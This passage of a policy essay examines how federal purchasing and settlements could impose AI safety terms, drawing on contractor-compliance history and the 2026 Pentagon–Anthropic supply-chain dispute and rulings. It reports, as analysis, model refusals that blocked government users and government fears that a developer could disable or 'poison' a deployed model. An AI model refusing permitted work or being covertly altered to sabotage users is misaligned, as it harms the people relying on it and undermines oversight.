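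Google and Microsoft also sell cloud services and office software to agencies, so a condition covering all of those purchases would put more of their revenue at risk. The government's power also depends on whether it can buy elsewhere. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Microsoft and others signed agreements for classified work, as IBTimes UK's *The Pentagon Signs 7 Tech Giants for Classified AI Deployment* reported. An agency that needs one particular model would have much less power to insist on conditions.

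Companies also consider more than federal revenue. When OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal, uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent in a day and downloads of Claude rose 51 percent over the same weekend, Quartz reported, citing the market research firm Sensor Tower. Such spikes can fade quickly, but they suggest that a developer may lose customers by accepting a term that the public thinks removes safeguards. A testing requirement is unlikely to have that effect. Anthropic could also afford to refuse. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that it had about $131 billion on hand, more than 250 times the public-sector revenue it had forecast.

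The government's purchasing power alone is enough to obtain testing, reporting and security terms from AI developers, but probably not a long delay or a limit on training.

### Hiring rules for contractors

Economists have studied the anti-discrimination rules for federal contractors more closely than any other condition on government contracts. Large employers had to report the race and sex of their workers every year whether or not they held federal contracts, so researchers could compare contractors with other employers.

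In *The Impact of Affirmative Action on Employment* (1984), Jonathan Leonard compared reports from more than 68,000 workplaces in 1974 and 1980. The Black share of the workforce grew faster at contractors than elsewhere, and reviews by federal officials appeared to add to the gains. Leonard also found that contractors' workplaces that negotiated higher hiring goals with officials hired more, but fell far short of those goals.

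Comparing contractors with other companies could mislead, because companies that seek federal contracts may differ from those that don't. In a 2016 study, Fidan Ana Kurtulus therefore followed more than 100,000 large companies from 1973 to 2003 and examined what happened when a company gained or lost contractor status. Black and Native American workers benefited most from the rules. In an earlier study of promotion into better-paid occupations, Kurtulus found that the progress came mainly before and during the early Reagan years, and again in the decade after 1991.

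Conrad Miller's *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017) estimates the effect of affirmative action rules for federal contractors by using differences in when workplaces came under them. Five years after a workplace came under the rules, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept growing at a similar pace after the workplace stopped being a contractor. Miller argues that the rules led employers to invest in better ways of screening applicants, which they had no reason to abandon later.

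That is encouraging for safety terms, since a developer that builds a good testing team for one contract may keep it afterward. But the change Miller measured was modest and took years. It also depended on a simple number that officials could collect from every employer, and nobody has a comparable number for how safe an AI developer is.

### Green buildings, accessible software and sleeping computers

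In the 2000s, some California cities required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a set of environmental standards, with each building certified by an outside body. Private developers did not have to comply. Timothy Simcoe and Michael Toffel, in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (2014), matched these cities with similar ones that had no such policy. In the cities with the policy, private developers adopted LEED more often, and more local architects and builders obtained LEED qualifications.

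Residents of a city that passes a green policy may already want greener buildings, which would make the policy look more effective than it was. Simcoe and Toffel tested for this with data on neighboring cities and still found an effect. Their explanation is that developers wouldn't plan green buildings until local experts existed, few people would train as experts until someone hired them, and the cities' own purchases created that first demand. Federal demand for outside testing might similarly help organizations that assess AI models, because they need steady customers before they can hire and train staff.

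Section 508, the law on accessible technology, has a more mixed record. Vendors had a reason to make every version of a product accessible, but they usually describe their own products' accessibility on a standard form, and agencies often buy and publish material that doesn't meet the law's requirements. In GSA's government-wide assessment for 2023, fewer than 30 percent of the most-viewed federal web pages and documents that agencies tested were fully compliant. The Justice Department is supposed to report on compliance every two years, but it published no reports between 2012 and 2023.

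The Energy Star program for computers had a quicker effect. The Environmental Protection Agency created the label in 1992 for computers that switched to low power when idle, and in 1993 President Clinton ordered agencies to buy computers that qualified. Within a few years, most new computers qualified. The order probably helped, but how much is unknown, because manufacturers had begun joining the program before it. The feature was also cheap, and a company saved nothing by making a separate version without it.

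Researchers from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory later walked through offices at night and found that most of the desktop computers left on were not asleep. The machines met the purchasing standard, but users or their software had kept the sleep feature from working. Similarly, a contractor could switch off a model's safeguards while installing it for an agency, so the assessor should test the system that staff will use.

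### Cybersecurity: FedRAMP

Cybersecurity is the closest comparison to AI safety. In both fields the product changes constantly, a failure may stay hidden for months, and the supplier knows much more than the buyer.

Under FedRAMP, a cloud company pays an accredited outside assessor to test its service against federal standards, and the government reads the report and decides whether to authorize it. The White House budget office issued its first memorandum on the program in December 2011, and Congress put the program into statute 11 years later.

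Authorizations under FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services, rose from 390 to 926 between mid-2017 and mid-2019, according to a GAO audit published in December 2019. But 15 of the 24 agencies GAO surveyed said they did not always use the program, and one was using 90 cloud services that had not gone through it. Companies have reported authorization costs from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million, which favors large suppliers.

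### Cybersecurity: the Pentagon's certification scheme

The Pentagon told its suppliers to meet 110 security requirements by the end of 2017 and at first let them attest to their own compliance. According to *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Schoemaker 2024), a 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they were failing many of the requirements, including some of the most basic.

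The Pentagon added reviews of its own, but compliance stayed poor. In a 2022 survey of 300 defense suppliers, 70 percent claimed to comply based on their own assessments, but only 13 percent met the minimum requirements, so at least four in five of the claims were wrong. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services, commissioned the survey, so the exact figures warrant some caution. The Pentagon's own 2022 report on audits of 117 suppliers also identified hundreds of unmet requirements.

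Contractors' self-assessments can be very wrong. In 2021 the contractor MORSECORP reported a security score of 104 out of a possible 110. A consultant it hired the next year put the score at minus 142. The company corrected its report only after it received a subpoena, and in 2025 it paid $4.6 million to settle a False Claims Act suit.

The Pentagon's original plan for the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) would have made most suppliers pass an outside inspection before they could win a contract. Suppliers objected to the expense. Frank Kendall, who later became Secretary of the Air Force, objected that private assessors would decide who could bid, which he considered the government's job. After receiving 850 public comments, the Pentagon cut the number of suppliers that needed an inspection from 221,286 to 78,085.

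Schoemaker reports the Pentagon's estimate that a self-assessment costs a company about $14,300 a year, compared with $37,000 for an outside assessment and certification. Neither figure includes the cost of meeting the security requirements. For a small company with $2 million in defense sales, the outside assessment would take nearly 2 percent of those sales. The Pentagon expected the whole scheme to cost industry about $4 billion a year.

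The certification rule began to apply to new contracts in November 2025, but it left most outside assessments until November 2026, almost nine years after suppliers were supposed to have met the requirements. If AI developers could certify their own safety tests for nine years, the first models they tested would be out of use long before anyone else checked the tests.

### Why some conditions became paperwork

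FedRAMP and LEED worked better than the Pentagon's early rules and Section 508 partly because someone other than the supplier examined the product. No study has compared these programs directly, and they differ in many other ways. But suppliers' false attestations are strong evidence against letting an AI developer certify its own results, even when lying could lead to a fraud case.

An outside assessment achieves little if agencies buy the product anyway. Agencies weakened FedRAMP whenever they used a service it had not authorized. They also need staff who can recognize a bad product. The Pentagon did not formally require its own staff to be trained on the 2017 security rules until 2020. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024), a Center for Democracy & Technology report, found that individual agencies lacked the capacity to evaluate AI vendors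 and relied on the vendors instead. A single expert office should therefore approve frontier models for all agencies, and contracting officers should not be able to waive its decisions.

The conditions that spread beyond government changed something that suppliers used for all their customers, such as a computer's circuits or an employer's hiring methods. An AI developer can prevent that spread by making a separate federal version of its model. Anthropic, for example, built Claude Gov for national security agencies. If a safety term covers only such a version, other users may gain nothing. The term should therefore cover the testing and monitoring systems that the developer uses for all its models, as far as the law allows.

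Assessing frontier AI developers would also be easier than inspecting 78,085 defense suppliers, because only about a dozen companies train frontier models. If an outside assessor tested four models a year from each of ten developers, at $1 million per test, the annual bill would be $40 million. That is four times CAISI's annual budget, but the developers could easily pay it, since it is only about 0.03 percent of the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. Small contractors that build products on these models could then rely on the developer's assessment and pay only to test what they had changed.

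## When the government uses its buying power against safeguards

The most forceful use of federal buying power on a frontier developer so far was an attempt to remove safeguards. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to shut the company out of all federal work. Two federal courts have since disagreed on whether that was legal.

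### A contract with two restrictions

American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret facility clearance. In July 2025, the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company.

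Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its commercial ones, and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude might identify a target and launch a strike by itself.

Anthropic could not see what military staff typed into Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these restrictions, so it would probably have learned of a breach only if someone had reported it.

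In fall 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary leading the negotiations, Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that surveillance law predated AI and did not address what AI made possible.

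On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general policy by instructing the department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. Such a term lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, regardless of the developer's policies. GSA put similar wording in the March draft of its clause for civilian agencies but later removed it.

### The ultimatum and the ban

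Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from every agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government needed it.

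Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide that kind of access. He had already offered several times to help the military move to another supplier.

The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that depended on it, such as the Pentagon, had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a company that makes army boots from using Claude to answer customer emails.

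Agencies began to comply within hours. GSA suspended Claude on USAi, the Office of Personnel Management blocked it, and State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Pentagon prepared most of its justification afterward. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Later that week the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all department systems within 180 days. Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he wrote to Amodei in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

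### Two statutes and two courts

Supply chain laws let officials exclude a technology supplier quickly, without the usual debarment process, if someone might tamper with its products. Hegseth used two such laws against Anthropic, which challenged each in a different court on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Enacted | 2011 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
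| What it protects | The Pentagon's national security systems | Information technology in federal agencies |
| Advance notice to the supplier | Not in the statute | Required, unless the matter is urgent |
| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, the only court allowed to review these actions |
| Ruling | Designation unlawful, August 2026 | Designation upheld, September 2026 |

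Under both laws, an official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Both define the risk in terms of sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions. The 2018 law is broader because it also covers extracting data and "otherwise manipulat[ing]" a product. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* attributes the different rulings partly to the different statutes.

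### The San Francisco rulings

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order and the designation under the older law. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

She relied mainly on the First Amendment. A company that alleges retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same thing anyway.

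The government argued that it had reacted to Anthropic's contract position, not its speech. Lin found evidence to the contrary in officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael had written that the risk grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The two restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. The government's lawyers also wrote that they feared Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed, so Lin concluded that the company could not have avoided punishment by signing.

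Judge Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by labeling it a threat before letting it respond. Nine days earlier, the D.C. Circuit had held that Hesai, a Chinese company, was entitled to notice before the Pentagon put it on a list of Chinese military companies, and Lin saw no reason to give an American company less protection.

Notice might have changed the outcome, because Michael's memo described the technology incorrectly. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government's lawyers stopped defending the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

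Lin held that § 3252 concerns covert sabotage by an enemy, and that a supplier does not become an enemy by openly insisting on its terms. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He did not tell Congress what less intrusive measures he had considered. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

Lin ruled only partly for Anthropic. She rejected its separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action. She emphasized that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

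The First Amendment reasoning is the most open to attack. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing to sell a product for certain uses is not speech, even when the company states its principles at the same time. Employers who objected to covering contraception, for instance, relied mainly on a religious freedom statute. If a court believes that the government punished the refusal and not the public statements, much of Lin's argument no longer holds.

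### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The D.C. Circuit took that view. In April, it had already declined to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war.

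On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in No. 26-1049, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a risk. He gave three reasons:

- Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.
- Those refusals had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for.
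- A dispute about whether Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed.

Lin had examined what appear to be some of the same incidents and found little cause for concern in them. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the operation, but nobody tried to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection. Katsas gave more weight to the uncertainty such incidents created.

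He rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to contest the decision. The 2018 law allows notice to come later in urgent cases. He rejected the First Amendment claim because, in his view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term it "deemed essential", not for supporting AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic's conduct fit the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, while Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box".

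Katsas's first reason is worrying for safeguards because it could be used against other developers too. Every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with a biological weapon, and none can predict every refusal. The government conceded in San Francisco that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model. An official who wanted to exclude OpenAI or Google could therefore point to the same kind of training, though they would still have to make the written findings. CCIA, a technology trade association, calls the precedent troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and warns that it leaves contractors more uncertain.

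The two rulings can stand together because they concern different measures. Lin's ruling covers the older designation, the government-wide ban, and Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings, which his lawyers admitted had no basis in statute. The D.C. Circuit's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it. The effect may be broader in practice. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

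On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority's rule gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary when the records of Congress point to a narrower set of threats. The request was still pending in November. Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

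### Who should decide how the military uses a model

The Pentagon has a good argument that a supplier should not hold a veto over lawful military operations. Voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws of war and surveillance, but nobody elected Amodei. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but an officer who wanted Claude to coordinate defenses against several hundred drones could not wait for the company to answer the phone.

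The same problem arises when the military buys Claude indirectly. If a contractor builds Claude into a targeting system, the Pentagon could discover the restriction only after it depended on the system. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize officials and decline their business.

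These are reasons to stop buying Claude for military work. They do not explain why the Treasury had to give it up, or why a contractor's unrelated use of it mattered. Anthropic had not tried to hold the Pentagon to the contract and offered to help it move to a competitor. A Lawfare article argued that "the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor." The constitutional objection is also stronger when a penalty has less to do with the purchase. Similarly, the government may decide what speech it funds but not what a recipient says elsewhere.

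The government's later conduct also makes it hard to believe that officials feared Anthropic would commit sabotage by planting hidden faults. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity. White House officials discussed working with the company on the model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using it.

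An "any lawful use" term is also less neutral than it sounds, because the law leaves large gaps. Agencies can buy some commercial data about Americans without a warrant, and a capable model could combine it into detailed profiles of millions of people. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban such weapons, and officials can rewrite it without Congress. The dispute was partly about who should fill these gaps until Congress does.

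### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The published contract language allows use for "all lawful purposes". It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the limit would weaken if officials loosened that policy. After public criticism, OpenAI added a term against intentionally using its system for domestic surveillance of Americans.

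In a memo to his staff on the day Anthropic lost the government's business, Amodei called the safeguards in its rival OpenAI's deal "safety theater". The two companies' safeguards were more evenly matched than he allowed. OpenAI said it would run its models in the cloud with its own safety filters and keep cleared employees involved. Anthropic had the stricter rule but no way to enforce it, while OpenAI accepted a looser rule and kept some technical control. A drafter who wants a use restriction to work should ask for both a strict rule and technical control.

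According to press accounts in April, Google agreed to allow classified use of its AI for "any lawful government purpose" and accepted that it had no right to veto lawful operational decisions. The contract reportedly included wording against mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but only as a statement of the parties' intent.

In June 2026 the administration turned to a more general measure, a national security presidential memorandum (NSPM-11) that provides for ending contracts with firms that do not comply. This threat is milder than a supply chain designation but probably more useful to officials, because it is harder to fight. Lin accepted in the ruling that the Pentagon may stop buying from a company whose terms it dislikes. A developer that lost its contract under the memorandum would have to prove that officials were punishing its speech.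 Evidence of that would be harder to find, because most officials will be more careful than Hegseth about what they post.

### A power that works in both directions

A contracting officer can use the same legal authority to require a developer to test its model or to forbid the developer from restricting the model's use. Hegseth issued his January instruction in one memorandum. A later secretary could use another to require human approval for every strike that an AI system recommends, and the secretary after that could withdraw the requirement.

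The government's position on safeguards can change without an election. The administration that signed the July 2025 contract while Anthropic's two restrictions were in force later demanded their removal.

Removing a safeguard is also easier than imposing one. The Pentagon needed only one capable developer to supply a model without Anthropic's restrictions, and OpenAI agreed the same day. Making outside testing universal would require every frontier developer to sign, including those with little interest in federal sales. Competition between suppliers helps a buyer that wants fewer limits, and it protects the public only if the buyer requires the same safeguards from all of them.

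A contract restriction cannot solve this, because the secretary's power to exclude a supplier comes from statute and applies whatever the parties agree. Congress could amend both supply chain laws so that a developer's openly stated limits on use and disclosed safety training do not count as sabotage or manipulation. It could also require notice before any designation of an American company, except in a documented emergency. Agencies could still buy from someone else, which was all the Pentagon needed to do in February.

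## How companies and officials can capture these tools

Officials and companies negotiate settlements and contracts mostly in private, so either side can shape the terms to serve its own interests. A well-connected company can get a lenient settlement. Large companies can help write the duties and accept ones that smaller rivals can't afford. Officials can use a company's need for approval to pursue political aims.

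### How AT&T kept Western Electric

The 1956 decree opened Bell's patents but let AT&T keep Western Electric, the main target of the lawsuit. A House antitrust subcommittee chaired by Emanuel Celler, a Democrat, investigated how this happened and reported in January 1959. Greene (1983), in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co*, recounted many of its findings while reviewing the settlement that later broke up the Bell System.

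The lobbying began under President Truman. In February 1952 the president of Bell Laboratories asked Defense Secretary Robert Lovett to help suspend the case until the Korean War ended. Nobody in Lovett's department had checked whether a trial would take Bell's engineers away from defense work, but he made the request, and the Attorney General refused it.

President Eisenhower's officials were more receptive to AT&T. On 27 June 1953, at a judicial conference in West Virginia, AT&T's general counsel, T. B. Price, met the new Attorney General, Herbert Brownell. According to a memorandum Price wrote eight months later, Brownell favored finding some way "to get rid of the case" and told him the company could easily identify practices to give up "with no real injury" to its business. The exact words are uncertain because of the delay. The subcommittee concluded that Brownell had shown a partiality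 "incompatible with the duties of his public office".

That summer the Defense Department asked AT&T to explain why it should want the case to end. The department did depend on AT&T, which built missiles and ran the Sandia weapons laboratory, as History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* recounts. But AT&T drafted its answer to look as if the department had written it, and a week later Defense Secretary Charles Wilson signed a nearly identical letter to Brownell, warning that losing Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation".

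The other checks were weak too. When the Justice Department asked the FCC whether AT&T needed to give up Western Electric, AT&T lobbied each commissioner individually. A staff lawyer drafted a paragraph admitting that the FCC didn't know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would have made them, but the commissioners left it out of their reply. The judge approved the decree at a hearing whose transcript is six pages long.

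The settlement still benefited the public in some ways. The free patents helped small inventors outside the telephone business, and California regulators had found that Western Electric charged 45 percent less than independent manufacturers. But when the Justice Department sued again 18 years later, one reason it gave was that the 1956 decree had been inadequate.

### Hewlett Packard Enterprise goes over the staff's heads

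In January 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying Juniper Networks for $14 billion. The two companies and Cisco together sold more than 70 percent of the wireless networks that large American organizations use. *Order Granting Motion for Entry of Final Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives an unusually full account of what followed, because a group of states won the right to obtain documents and question the participants.

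HPE hired three well-connected advisers, one of whom had helped find candidates for senior Justice Department jobs. It offered to license some of Juniper's software. The Antitrust Division's leaders wanted Juniper's whole wireless business sold instead, and the division's head, Gail Slater, told HPE she did not want to deal with its lobbyists. HPE then appealed to the department's chief of staff and its acting associate attorney general. Its representatives also took their case to officials at the CIA and the Pentagon.

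HPE and the senior officials settled on 27 June, less than two weeks before the trial. HPE agreed to license the software and to sell Instant On, a product line for smaller businesses, whose share of the market was about 0.1 percent. HPE also sent the department a draft of the government's competitive impact statement. William Rinner, then the division's head of merger enforcement, said the department changed little in the draft except to remove a promise about prices. Within weeks of the settlement, the department fired Rinner and Roger Alford, Slater's principal deputy, for what it called insubordination. Slater left in February 2026.

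A more innocent explanation for the weak terms is that the government might have lost at trial. The merged company would have had about 27 percent of the market, below the 30 percent at which courts generally presume that a merger is illegal, and it would have remained much smaller than Cisco. But the people who had prepared the case for trial knew those risks and were still holding out for stronger terms.

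Judge P. Casey Pitts approved the settlement on 12 August 2026. He weighed it against the possibility that, if he refused, the government would drop the case and let the merger proceed without conditions. He also held that a judge may not reject a decree solely because of how the parties reached it.

The parties left out HPE's "Invest in America" plan, which offered more than $70 billion of domestic spending and up to $75 million for university engineering programs. Pitts called the plan irrelevant because it had no connection to the wireless market. A frontier developer facing a break-up could make a similar offer, such as $1 billion for safety research. Safety advocates might welcome the money, but the developer would have bought its way out of the competition case. Requiring each term to address the alleged violation guards against such deals as well as against overreaching officials.

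### Live Nation and the states that kept going

The case against Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster, allows a rare comparison between a settlement and a trial. The Justice Department announced a settlement on 9 March 2026, a week into the trial. Judge Arun Subramanian called it "entirely unacceptable" that the parties had signed a term sheet the previous Thursday but did not tell him until late on Sunday, according to the Associated Press' *Justice Department and Live Nation reach settlement over illegal monopoly case*. A month earlier, *Trump Justice Department Poised to Preserve Ticketmaster Monopoly* (Dayen, 2026) had reported that Kellyanne Conway, a former Trump adviser, was among the lobbyists seeking a deal.

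The settlement let Live Nation keep Ticketmaster. In return, the company agreed to a $280 million fund, a four-year limit on exclusive deals with venues, a 15 percent cap on fees at its amphitheaters and access for rival ticket sellers to Ticketmaster's systems. The law firm Paul, Weiss reported that six states joined the settlement, while 33 states and the District of Columbia continued with the trial. On 15 April the jury found in favor of the remaining plaintiffs on every claim.

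After the verdict, it is hard to defend the settlement as the best that a weak case could get. The verdict doesn't prove that lobbyists got Live Nation better terms, and no court has found that they did. The Justice Department argues, and may be right, that its terms will free artists and venues much sooner than anything the states can win (Law360, *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*). In late November, Houghton's *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (2026) still listed the review of the settlement and the states' attempt at a break-up as matters for 2027. The law firm Manatt expected Live Nation to present the federal settlement as the benchmark for the states' remedy (*Federal Jury Finds Live Nation and Ticketmaster Act as Monopoly*). A lenient settlement can therefore weaken the remedy in a stronger case that other plaintiffs have already won.

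### The national security argument

AT&T and HPE both sought help from defense or intelligence officials, and AT&T did so again after the government sued it a second time. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger opposed the second lawsuit, and in 1981 a task force from several Cabinet departments recommended that President Reagan drop it. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, the effort failed because William Baxter, the head of the Antitrust Division, thought the case was sound, and his superior, Attorney General William French Smith, resented other departments' interference. The Justice Department's leaders were ready to settle with AT&T in 1953 and with HPE in 2025. The strength of the security argument seems to have mattered less than whether the Attorney General's office would back the Antitrust Division.

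A frontier developer could make the national security argument more persuasively than HPE did. The Pentagon uses several developers' models in classified work, and it gave itself six months to remove Claude because it could not stop using it sooner. If the Justice Department sued OpenAI, the company could say that the case would distract its engineers and help China. Officials who rely on its models might agree without checking, as Lovett did in 1952. Any department that asks for leniency should have to publish its own analysis, say who wrote it and explain which work would suffer.

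### Duties that only large companies can carry

A company that controls a safety standard can use it to keep rivals out. AT&T long banned customers from attaching other companies' devices to its telephones. The ban covered the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over the mouthpiece for privacy. AT&T told the FCC that the cup distorted speech and so harmed the person at the other end. The FCC sided with AT&T, but a federal appeals court then ruled that customers could use their telephones in ways that harmed nobody else.

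After the FCC opened the network to other companies' telephones in 1968, AT&T insisted that customers connect them through a protective device that only AT&T supplied. Competitors complained that AT&T was slow to deliver it. The rule addressed a real danger, since faulty equipment can damage a network, but AT&T decided what counted as protection and gained from delays.

Compliance costs can have a similar effect even when no one intends it. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracks more than 27,000 websites as the European Union began to enforce its privacy regulation in 2018. Within a week, the sites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most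 of the change faded by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

The burden on AI developers would be just as uneven. If an outside test costs $1 million, a developer that releases four models a year would pay $4 million. That is less than 0.01 percent of OpenAI's revenue, which was running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, but a tenth of the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million. Exempting small companies could leave dangerous models untested, because small companies can train them too. A better rule would charge every developer in proportion to its revenue and use the money to test any model above a capability threshold.

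Large companies may also lobby for a rule that is expensive to follow. In *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), a small coal company alleged that the miners' union and the largest coal producers had persuaded the Labor Department to set a high minimum wage for companies that sold coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer. Small mines then struggled to compete for the contracts. The Supreme Court held that joint lobbying of officials does not violate the antitrust laws, even when its purpose is to eliminate competition. The leading AI developers could likewise lobby for a testing rule that suits their own laboratories.

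A duty to give rivals access can also make them more dependent on the company it was meant to restrain. AEG, a competing concert promoter, made this objection to the Live Nation settlement in a filing, according to ArtistDirect's *AEG and Promoter Louis Messina Urge Judge to Reject DOJ Settlement* (2026). AEG estimated that Ticketmaster would keep about 6,500 of the 7,500 yearly events at major venues, and that only about 170 more events would open to rivals. Those rivals would have to connect to Ticketmaster's systems, pay for the connection and perhaps reveal sensitive commercial data. AEG has an interest in a tougher remedy, but the risk would be similar if a settlement made Google license a misuse filter that ran on Google's own servers, because smaller developers would send their users' requests to a competitor.

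### Omnicom and political advertising

In June 2025 the FTC cleared the advertising group Omnicom to buy its rival Interpublic for $13.5 billion, combining the third- and fourth-largest American buyers of advertising space into the largest in the world. The FTC's complaint alleged that agencies had coordinated, sometimes through industry associations, to keep advertisements off certain websites and apps. As a condition of the merger, the proposed order barred Omnicom from agreeing with others to steer advertising away from publishers because of their political or ideological views, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Agreement Containing Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025).

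That version has a respectable antitrust argument behind it, since competitors who agree not to deal with someone may be breaking the law. The final order, which the FTC approved in September after public comments, seems to go further. According to the FTC (2025), it stops Omnicom from denying advertising money to publishers because of their viewpoint, unless an individual client expressly asks it to. This appears to cover choices that Omnicom makes alone, which antitrust law usually leaves to the company. The FTC also appointed a compliance monitor.

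Critics came from different political camps. *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger*, from the consumer group Public Knowledge, argued that the order ignored the merger's more likely effects on competition. The group's policy counsel, Elise Phillips, told MediaPost that the FTC was now policing "lawful expressive conduct" (*FTC Gives Final Omnicom/IPG Approval, Imposes Ideological Restrictions*, 2025). The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, saw the order as early confirmation that the administration would use antitrust enforcement to fight perceived bias against conservatives.

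Omnicom had little reason to resist, because it wanted to close the deal and its clients could still choose where to advertise. No judge reviewed the order. Publishers and advertisers could comment on it but not block it.

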